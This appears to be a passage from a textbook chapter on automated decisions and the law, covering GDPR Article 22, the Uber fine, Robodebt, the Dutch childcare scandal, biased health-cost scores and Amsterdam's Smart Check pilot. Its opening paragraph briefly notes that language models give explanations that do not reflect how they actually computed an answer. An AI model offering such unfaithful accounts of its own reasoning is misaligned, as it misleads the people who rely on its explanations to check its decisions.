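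The authority also rejects the idea that a language model can explain itself. If someone asks a model for the square root of 9, it produces the answer 3, and if they ask why, it produces the explanation that 3 times 3 is 9. This justifies the answer but does not describe how the model computed it. The experiments on unfaithful reasoning described earlier support this position. It is uncertain whether the authority would instead accept an explanation based on running the model repeatedly with one fact changed.

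If the authority keeps to this view, institutions effectively cannot use the most complex models for fully automated decisions about loans or jobs. They can still use them to advise a person, because Article 22 does not apply if a person really decides. An institution with an opaque model therefore has a reason to add a human reviewer. If the review is weak, applicants could end up worse off, because they would lose the right to an explanation without gaining a real check on the decision.

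Like the CJEU, the authority allows companies to limit an explanation to protect a real trade secret. It also allows limits to prevent gaming. A general worry about either is not enough, and a company may not refuse all explanation. The guidelines were a draft, and the consultation on them closed on 26 May 2026. The authority planned to publish guidance later in the year, according to the programme for its workshop *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making* at the privacy conference CPDP.

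### The fine against Uber

The same authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros in August 2026 for automated decisions about drivers. The case began in 2020, when a French human rights organisation complained to the French regulator on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority took it over because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software monitored how drivers behaved and how customers rated them. It temporarily blocked accounts for suspected fraud, for instance because a driver seemed to have taken a detour to raise the fare. Low ratings could lead to a temporary or permanent block. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, reports that the Dutch authority found that no person had been involved. A blocked driver could earn nothing through the platform, so the effect was clearly significant. The authority also found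 that Uber had not told drivers enough about how it made these decisions.

Uber disputes both the facts and the amount of the fine. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated a permanent one (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also said that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. That number covers a single year and excludes suspected fraud, so it does not show how many drivers the system blocked in total, and the authority has not published that figure either.

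The fine depends on the company's size as well as the harm. EU law allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, and PPC Land calculates that this one is about 1.85%. Uber has appealed, and courts often reduce or cancel such penalties. By May 2026, about 40% of the 7.1 billion euros in GDPR fines that regulators had announced was annulled or under challenge. The authority says Uber has stopped the practice. The fine will not compensate the drivers, but a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data is preparing a class action.

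The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a person should have looked at the decisions before Uber suspended the drivers. A later review would not have given a driver back the days he could not work. Lena's benefits office also suspends first and reviews later, although, unlike Uber, it might have a law that authorises this.

### How much human involvement is enough

Article 22 applies only to decisions made *solely* by automated means, so an institution may be tempted to avoid it by adding a reviewer who changes nothing. In July 2025 the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published guidance on meaningful human intervention, which it announced in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). The regulator had argued in its draft that reviewers need real power to overrule the system and must do so when there is good reason.

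California defines human involvement more exactly. Its privacy regulations apply when technology replaces a person's judgement in important decisions, such as those about loans, housing or jobs. A business can avoid them only if the person involved knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Ana's officer has two minutes per file, so she probably doesn't do the required analysis. But nobody outside the lender can see how she works, so checking this depends on honest records or an inspection.

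The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also includes a test of whether human involvement is meaningful. Unlike the GDPR, it lets institutions make most automated decisions without relying on one of the three exceptions. They still have to tell people about the decision, let them respond and provide human intervention on request. The GDPR's stricter rule remains for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A British lender therefore does not have to justify automating Ana's refusal, but has to respond if she contests it.

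The EU may move in a similar direction. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The new text would allow an institution to automate a decision even if a person could have made it. Ana's lender could then rely on the contract exception more easily. The Dutch government has warned that some of the proposed changes to the GDPR threaten core principles of data protection. In August 2026 PPC Land still described the text as in flux.

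The EU's AI Act sets design requirements for systems whose uses it classifies as high-risk, including credit scoring, hiring and decisions about public benefits. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. It explicitly mentions automation bias. Institutions that use these systems must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. However, the experiments on reviewers showed that people who can override a system do not always do so at the right time.

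Article 86 closes a gap in Article 22 by also covering decisions that a person made with a high-risk system's help. It gives people a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. Mira would have this right whether or not a manager approved her rejection. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right.

An amendment to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, the *National Law Review* reported that month. For uses such as lending and hiring, Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027. It is less clear whether the delay covers Article 86, which is in a different chapter but depends on the same definition of a high-risk system.

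Australia imposes a much lighter duty. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by its Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions a computer program makes or substantially contributes to, and which kinds of personal information the program uses.

| Law | Decisions covered | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Fully automated, with significant effects | Prohibition with exceptions, explanation, human intervention, chance to contest |
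| AI Act, Article 86 | Made with a high-risk system, even if a person decides | Explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| UK Act of 2025 | Significant, without meaningful human involvement | Information, human intervention, chance to contest |
| California's regulations | Important, without human involvement that meets the three conditions | Notice, information on request, and an opt-out or an appeal to a person |
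| Australia, from December 2026 | Significant, made or substantially supported by a program | General statement in the privacy policy |

All these laws except Australia's rely on the person to act, and many people don't know they can. In a survey of 1,480 Dutch residents that the regulator published in April 2026, nearly two in five did not know they had a right to human intervention, according to PPC Land. Job applicants often lack information too. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes online assessments in which the employer sees more detailed results than the candidate. Mira can hardly dispute what the supermarket chain was told about her if she doesn't know what it was.

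### Robodebt

Two governments caused great harm with automated systems before most of these laws applied. The Australian system used no machine learning.

Robodebt was a scheme for finding people who had been overpaid welfare. It began in 2015, and most of the work moved to an automated online system the following year. The system compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their annual income in tax office records. If the figures differed, the person was asked to explain. If they did not answer, or could not prove what they had earned, the system spread their annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from that.

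An invented example shows what went wrong. Tom earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and receives a benefit of 600 dollars a fortnight for the other half. He reports everything correctly. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar he earns above 200 in a fortnight. The calculation is

average income = 13 × 2,000 / 26 = 1,000 per fortnight

supposed overpayment = 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = 400 per fortnight

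supposed debt = 13 × 400 = 5,200

Tom owes nothing, because he earned nothing in the fortnights when he received the benefit. The same calculation gives the right answer for someone with a steady income all year, but it fails for people with casual or seasonal work, who are also the most likely to need benefits for part of a year.

The law required officials to assess income fortnight by fortnight. Before Robodebt, staff who found a discrepancy usually investigated it, for instance by asking the employer for pay records. Under the scheme, people had to prove that they did not owe the money, sometimes with payslips several years old.

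Several people could have stopped the scheme early. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an official inquiry that reported in 2023, found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law. The proposal went to the cabinet the next year without that warning. The Commission found that Scott Morrison, then the responsible minister and later prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled, which he denies. Senior officials also later had chances to seek proper legal advice.

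By early 2017, newspapers and campaigners had explained the averaging method to the public. This helped people correct their own debts, but it did not end the scheme. Members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals repeatedly ruled that averaging could not establish a debt. The government did not appeal, and because the tribunal did not publish these decisions, the government could cancel one person's debt and continue to pursue everyone else. The Commission found that the departments misled the national ombudsman's office about the legal position when it investigated in 2017.

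Court challenges ended the scheme. Lawyers from a legal aid service brought test cases, and in November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that the debt of one claimant, Deanna Amato, was invalid. A few days earlier, it had announced that it would no longer rely on averaging alone. In a later class action, the court noted that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.7 billion dollars from about 433,000 people. The government repaid around 750 million dollars it had collected and agreed to pay another 112 million in compensation.

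Money could not undo all the harm. The Commission heard from families of people who had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and referred individuals, whose names it kept sealed, to other bodies for possible action. In 2024 the public service commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct. Most of the harm had happened many years earlier, and several of those responsible could no longer be disciplined because they had left the service.

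The scheme failed at tracking, in the sense used earlier, because Tom's real income made no difference to the result unless he could prove it. The cause was not that nobody understood the system. The explanation "we divided your annual income by 26" would have been concise, intelligible and true, and it might even have met the standard that the CJEU later set. But Tom also needed someone who would be obliged to stop the scheme once he showed that the rule was wrong.

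### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and checks it afterwards. From 2013, after press reports about benefit fraud, it used a learned risk model to score applications, and staff examined those with the highest scores. One of the model's features was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. According to a 2021 Amnesty International study of the model, the staff did not learn why an application had received a high score.

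The model selected whom to check, but officials decided the consequences and applied the law extremely harshly. If childcare cost a family 10,000 euros a year, the allowance covered 9,000, and the parents could prove that they had paid only 900 of the remaining 1,000, the administration demanded back the whole 9,000. Officials also stopped payments to entire groups of parents who used the same childcare agency because they suspected most of them of fraud. Tens of thousands of families got into trouble, and some lost their homes.

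Many people had the power to stop this. In 2017, a lawyer inside the tax administration wrote that the administration had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow her advice. The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of the same group that year. The country's highest administrative court could have rejected the all-or-nothing rule but upheld it until October 2019. Parliament had passed the legislation and demanded a hard line on fraud.

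The parents' lawyer, two members of parliament and journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL exposed the affair. In its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), a parliamentary committee concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised the government, parliament and the administrative courts. A fuller parliamentary inquiry in 2024, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law"), examined how fraud policy had gone wrong across all three institutions.

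The cabinet resigned in January 2021, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, also led the next government. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax administration. The data protection authority found that the administration's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory, and fined it 2.75 million euros. One part of the state paid this fine to another. Parents received compensation, many of them only after waiting years longer.

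An explanation of the risk model would have helped expose the use of nationality, but it would not have protected a parent from the demand for 9,000 euros, which followed from a rule that officials and judges could read for themselves. Article 22 may not cover a model that only selects files, because a person examines each file before anyone decides. Based on the SCHUFA judgment, one could argue that the selection itself can be a decision if its consequences are serious enough.

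The Dutch government uses automated tools to select tax returns and benefit applications for checks, so in 2024 it asked the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, whether such tools need further legislation. The authority responded in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). In August 2025, nearly five years after the parliamentary report, it wrote to the tax administration again. Its letter, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), urgently asked for a plan to test the selection tools against Article 22.

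## Ethical choices in designing social technologies

Robodebt and the Dutch risk model had serious faults before they processed any claims. Officials had already decided what to look for, which records to use and what would happen to the people the system flagged. A *social technology* is a procedure or tool that an institution uses to manage people, such as an exam, a benefits rule or a predictive system. Designing one requires value judgements, whether or not the designers notice.

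### Five choices before the first case

Before the benefits office could score Lena's claim, somebody had to make at least five choices.

| Choice | What the office chose | What it could have chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Recover money paid in error | Find people who are entitled to the allowance but don't claim it |
| Target variable | Whether an investigator recorded an overpayment | Whether the overpayment was large and survived an appeal |
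| Data | Claims that investigators had picked out | A random sample of all claims |
| Threshold | The score that keeps investigators busy | The score above which most flags are correct |
| Action | Suspend the payment, then look | Phone the claimant and keep paying |

The choices affect one another. Suppose a missed overpayment costs the office 300 euros, and somebody puts the harm of wrongly suspending an honest claimant at 2,700 euros. By the same reasoning as for the lender's threshold, the office should suspend a payment only if the chance of an overpayment is above 2,700 / (2,700 + 300), or 90%. If it phones people instead, and the time and worry caused by a needless call are valued at 75 euros, the cut-off is 75 / (75 + 300), or 20%. A 40% chance of an overpayment therefore justifies a call but not a suspension. Somebody has to choose the figure of 2,700 because it isn't in the office's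 records, and leaving it out has the same effect as setting it to zero.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

A badly chosen target can do harm even if the system predicts it well. Many American health systems use a commercial score to select patients with complex illnesses for extra help, such as a dedicated nurse. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used score whose target was the cost of a patient's care. Cost seems a reasonable target because sick people need more treatment and bills are easy to count.

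But bills also depend on access to care. Suppose two patients have the same three chronic illnesses. One sees specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year, while the other can't take time off work and costs $7,000. A programme for everyone with predicted costs above $10,000 would help only the first. American health care spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The developer left race out of the features, but this did not prevent the bias. Comparing the predictions with actual bills would not have revealed it, because the score predicted costs about equally well for both groups.

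Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. In a separate test of new targets, they trained three models on the same records and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

| Target variable | Black patients among the top 3% |
|---|---|
| Total cost of care | 14.1% |
| Cost of avoidable care, such as emergency visits | 21.0% |
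| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share without any new data. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a score that combined predictions of cost and health, and tried it on the records of about 3.7 million patients. Among patients with equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic illnesses than white patients under the old score and 7,758 more under the new one, a reduction of 84%. Because the test used only records, it does not show how many patients got better care.

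Within days of publication, New York's insurance and health regulators told UnitedHealth, which owns the manufacturer, Optum, to stop using the system unless it could show that the system did not discriminate. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) still listed Optum's product among eight important systems in use.

Even a better measure of illness doesn't settle the causal question of which patients the programme would help most. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare point out that the programme assumes patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. That may be false, as in the tutoring example.

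### Social physics and piecemeal reform

Designers also disagree about how an institution should learn what to change. In *Social Physics* (2014), Alex Pentland, a computer scientist at MIT, argues that the flow of ideas between people largely explains how well groups perform. Phones, payment records and wearable sensors can now measure these flows, so institutions can adjust them. In one study, staff at a bank's call centre wore badges that recorded whom they talked to but not what they said. The teams that talked more among themselves worked faster. The manager then let each team take its coffee break together instead of one person at a time, and the average time per call fell by 8%.

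Pentland argues that this approach replaces guesses about an average citizen or worker with evidence about what people actually do. He also wants individuals to have rights over their own data. Nicholas Carr objects in *The Limits of Social Engineering* (2014) that patterns of influence are products of history, money and prejudice. A model that takes them as given will help institutions run the existing order more smoothly, but won't help them question it. Shoshana Zuboff, in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), objects that tuning people's behaviour from above bypasses their judgement and democratic politics. The coffee breaks seem harmless, and the staff probably enjoyed them. But the bank chose faster calls as the goal, and the data could not show whether staff or customers wanted something else.

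The philosopher Karl Popper based his approach to social reform on how little planners know. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he contrasted *utopian engineering*, which rebuilds society from a blueprint, with *piecemeal social engineering*. The piecemeal engineer picks an urgent evil, makes a limited change, compares the result with what she expected and corrects her mistakes. Popper thought people could agree more easily on existing evils than on an ideal. He also thought that when a government changes everything at once, nobody can tell which change caused which effect.

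The benefits office could state a reform as a prediction: "If we keep paying people during an inquiry, evictions will fall, and unrecovered overpayments will rise by less than 5%." Either half could turn out to be false, whereas no result could refute a promise to "modernise enforcement".

A common criticism of Popper is that small reforms leave the causes of a problem in place. A fairer way to choose whom to investigate will not help much if benefits are too low to live on. Some reforms also work only in combination, so testing each separately would wrongly condemn them all. Popper's defenders can reply that his examples included larger changes, such as health and unemployment insurance. In *Reforms as Experiments* (1969), the psychologist Donald Campbell similarly urged governments to introduce policies in ways that allow a fair test. He saw that officials often resist this because they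 have staked their reputations on a policy before anyone knows whether it works. He advised them to commit to solving the problem instead of to one solution.

The two approaches can overlap, since the new coffee breaks were also a small change with a measured result. They differ more in how they treat criticism. Popper expected the people affected by a reform to complain, and regarded their complaints as evidence. Sensor badges record when someone talks less, but don't record any objection she has to the badge.

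### Value-sensitive design

Batya Friedman and her colleagues at the University of Washington developed *value-sensitive design* from the 1990s onwards, as a way to bring such objections into the design process early. It combines three kinds of investigation, which designers repeat as they learn more. The supermarket chain that rejected Mira could have gone through them as follows:

1. *Conceptual.* The designers list everyone the system affects, including people who never use it, such as the father Mira cared for. They then work out which values are at stake and what each one means. Fairness, for example, might mean that nobody loses points for caring for a relative.
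2. *Empirical.* They interview applicants, recruits and managers, observe how hiring works, and check whether people understand the form and what they would object to.
3. *Technical.* They examine how particular features of the software support or undermine these values. A form that asks for employment dates but not for reasons makes carers look like people who could not find work.

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel suggests that designers translate a value into a norm, and the norm into a testable requirement. In Mira's case, the value is fairness, the norm is that caring must not count against an applicant, and the requirement is that two applications that differ only in a gap for care get the same score.

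Noëmi Manders-Huits objected in *What Values in Design?* (2011) that value sensitive design lacks an ethical theory. Designers can use it to learn that managers value speed and applicants value a fair hearing, but not to decide which should prevail. Designers who start with a ready-made list of values may also miss values that aren't on it. The method also provides no remedy when a company listens to applicants and then ignores them.

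It can still expose faults that designers would otherwise miss. Rotterdam stopped using a welfare-fraud model after journalists found that it was biased against groups such as women and parents. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that people could have identified these biases before the city used the model, by examining its categories in light of the history of Dutch welfare.

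### Kroll's argument that no system is wholly inscrutable

A developer might answer that a learned model is too complex for this kind of scrutiny. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, rejects the excuse. His argument can be put as follows:

1. People build or buy every system for a purpose, and at some point they decide that it is good enough for that purpose.
2. They must have some grounds for that decision, even if the grounds are informal.
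3. Others can examine the purpose, the grounds and the alternatives without following every calculation. They can also measure what goes into the system, what comes out and what happens to people as a result.
4. So no system is wholly inscrutable, and those who keep one opaque have chosen to do so.

Kroll imagines a lending model that learns that well-dressed borrowers are more likely to repay. Without tracing the calculation, a reviewer can see that nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, and should reject the model. Kroll would ask developers to say who set the requirements, which alternatives they considered, why they rejected them and how they know that the system does what they intended. He calls it malpractice to apply a learning program to data without thinking about such things, and he considers these questions more useful than a right to have each output explained.

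The health-care score supports much of this. Anyone who asked what it predicted, and why, would have learned that the target was cost, and someone who knew about unequal access to care could then have seen the danger. Kroll's questions also help with tracing, because answering them identifies the people who judged the system fit for use.

But complexity can hide a fault even from an honest developer, as happened with the neural network in the pneumonia project. Kroll could rightly reply that using such a network is a choice. Kroll would then be conceding that some models are opaque in a way that should worry a doctor, while still blaming whoever decides to use them.

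Kroll also recognises that people outside an institution often can't get the design documents, and that publishing information does not guarantee that anyone will act on it, as with Robodebt.

### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang and colleagues think careful design is not enough for a large class of systems. They define *predictive optimisation* as the use of machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes and make decisions about them on that basis. Their example is an imaginary American state, West Dakota, that abolishes the minimum driving age. Anyone who passes a driving test gets a licence if a model predicts a low risk of an accident. The state expects fewer accidents among teenagers and more licences. The example illustrates most of their seven objections:

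| Objection | In West Dakota |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Teenagers with a low score believe they are safe and drive less carefully |
| The target differs from what people care about | Accidents are rare, so the developers use speeding offences instead |
| The training data don't match the people scored | No driver in the data was under 16 |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A crash also depends on other drivers and on chance |
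| Errors fall unequally on different groups | Neighbourhood and wealth predict risk, so poor teenagers lose out |
| People can't contest the result effectively | A rejected teenager can appeal but doesn't know what to dispute |
| People adapt to the measure | Families move to richer neighbourhoods |

Developers can deal with some of these faults, for instance by running experiments or setting up a proper appeals process. But this takes time, money and staff, and developers sell such systems by promising to save all three. Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive optimisation fails by its own standards of accuracy, fairness and efficiency. They want people to treat each system as illegitimate until its developers show how it avoids the seven faults. At present, journalists and campaigners usually have to prove that a system does harm.

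To test their argument, they reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight, including COMPAS and Allegheny County's child-welfare tool. They report evidence for every objection in every case, but they rate it as partial in 34 of the 56 combinations, meaning it comes from a similar system or from their own analysis. They attribute the partial ratings to companies' secrecy and a shortage of research. Even if they are right, the table supports demanding evidence from developers more strongly than it supports the claim that all eight systems fail in all seven ways.

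They object to some uses more than others. They accept that a travel agency may predict who wants a holiday and send those people advertisements. They set a higher standard when the consequences are more severe, when the decision-maker is a government, when people have no alternative, or when the decision imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity.

Defenders of prediction reply that unaided people may decide even worse. Human judgement is expensive and inconsistent, and a formula did at least as well in most of Grove and Meehl's comparisons. Fixed rules, such as an income limit for a benefit, can be crude, and governments rarely test whether they work. Wang and colleagues accept that prediction compares well with both, but they point out other options, such as a simple formula that people can calculate by hand. Institutions could also provide more of a scarce resource. In a *partial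 lottery*, they choose at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard. If the supermarket chain did this, Mira would have the same chance of an interview as any other qualified applicant, and nobody would have to claim to know who will still be working there in a year.

Defenders of predictive systems are right that if only new systems have to be justified, an office can reject every imperfect model and keep caseworkers whose mistakes nobody has measured. Discrimination can also go unnoticed if nobody checks for it. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes an internal analysis at the Dutch benefits agency UWV, which reportedly found that the agency's fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. If staff caused this pattern, an audit limited to algorithms would miss it.

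### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair system

Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the city's unusually careful attempt to build a fair system, which included measuring its caseworkers' mistakes. When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the person's home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, a model to make this decision in place of caseworkers. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find more real errors and avoid bias.

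The city followed most of the advice from experts on responsible AI. It used a readable model with 15 features, of the same kind that exposed the asthma error. It left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The city's entry in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists assessments of the effects on privacy and human rights, and staff training against automation bias. One employee would check each flag, a second would investigate and a third would decide. The city also gave journalists the model and ran tests for them.

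Consultation went less well, because the people Smart Check would affect could change its features but not the decision to build it. In 2021 officials presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member body that includes welfare recipients and their advocates. Its comments led the city to use fewer features and to drop age. But in March 2022 the Participation Council said that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It considered the method disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city continued with the project. Elected city council members heard about it only in the month the pilot was set to begin.

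The designers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and then tried it on recent applications, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch nationals | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
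| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate whom the model flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated people without Dutch nationality worse by the first three measures, but it treated Dutch nationals worse by the last, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

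An imperfect model generally can't satisfy all these measures at once if errors are more common in one group. Suppose 40 of 100 applications in one group contain errors, and 20 of 100 in another. A model flags half the errors in each group, and a third of its flags are wrong in each. It then wrongly flags 10 of the 60 correct applications in the first group, or 17%, but only 5 of the 80 in the second, or 6%. A flag is equally likely to be right in both groups, but a correct application is nearly three times as likely to be flagged in the first. In Amsterdam, nobody could be sure that errors were more common among non-Dutch applicants, because the records reflected the judgement of past investigators.

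The designers corrected the bias by *reweighting* the training data. They gave more weight to Western applicants whose cases merited investigation and to non-Western applicants whose cases did not, and less weight to the rest. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. However, Lighthouse Reports found that the correction widened a gap the city had not examined, between full-time parents and other people.

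The 2023 pilot covered nearly 1,600 real applications. Smart Check flagged more people than the city intended and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding cases that merited investigation. The bias also returned in the opposite direction, with Smart Check now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

The excess of flags is fairly easy to explain, since more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of applicants. A higher threshold would probably have helped. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though with only 1,600 applications, some of it may be chance. Lighthouse Reports adds that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications.

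In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a system that showed enormous bias. The project manager had wanted about another year of testing. The city estimates it spent 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for a consultancy.

Smart Check failed, but the pilot worked as Popper wanted reforms to work, because the city set out what it expected and stopped when the results were different. The safeguards could not make the model fair, but they revealed its unfairness early. But stopping meant returning to caseworkers who, by Amsterdam's own measurements, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said that going back to the old process was also a decision. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council said its members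 had always considered that process discriminatory. The city promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times.

### An order for design decisions

Amsterdam worked hard on the model's features and fairness, but settled the purpose before it consulted the people affected. The cases support a different order:

1. *Agree on the problem.* Ask the people affected and their elected representatives before choosing a tool, and give at least one of these groups the power to refuse it.
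2. *Choose the action.* Look for the mildest one that would work, because it determines how much a mistake hurts.
3. *Compare other methods.* A clearer form, a simple rule, a lottery or more staff may be enough.
4. *Choose the target and check the data.* Compare the target with what actually matters, as Obermeyer and colleagues compared cost with illness, and find out who is missing from the records and who assigned the labels.
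5. *Set the threshold and the measure of fairness.* Do this in public, using cases like those the system will really meet.
6. *Measure current practice.* Apply the same tests to the people who make the decisions now.
7. *Test the whole policy.* Announce beforehand which results would end the trial.

Testing a whole policy means measuring its outcomes as well as counting correct flags. Amsterdam could have assigned new applications at random to caseworkers, to Smart Check, or to an employee who phoned applicants to sort out unclear answers. It could then have compared how many people in each group ended up in debt, how long they waited for money and how much the city paid in error. If the phone calls had worked best, the city would have learned that it didn't need a better model. A trial exposes some people to an inferior process, so the city should have fixed known faults before starting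 and corrected wrong decisions quickly.

An institution can decide not to build a system at any of these steps, and some critics think governments should never build one for risk profiling. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) describes such profiling as a smokescreen for structural discrimination and inequality. The organisation wants a ban, and wants public bodies to stop using these systems before it takes effect (van Trigt, *Amnesty International*, 2026). Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that checks such systems, would allow profiling of welfare recipients under strictly defined conditions. A ban would prevent harm that trials reveal only after it has happened, but it would also rule out a system that proved fairer than the caseworkers.

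The choice also depends on the system's purpose. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam informally and opposed Smart Check, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. Such a system would make mistakes too, but a false positive might mean only that someone gets an unnecessary letter.
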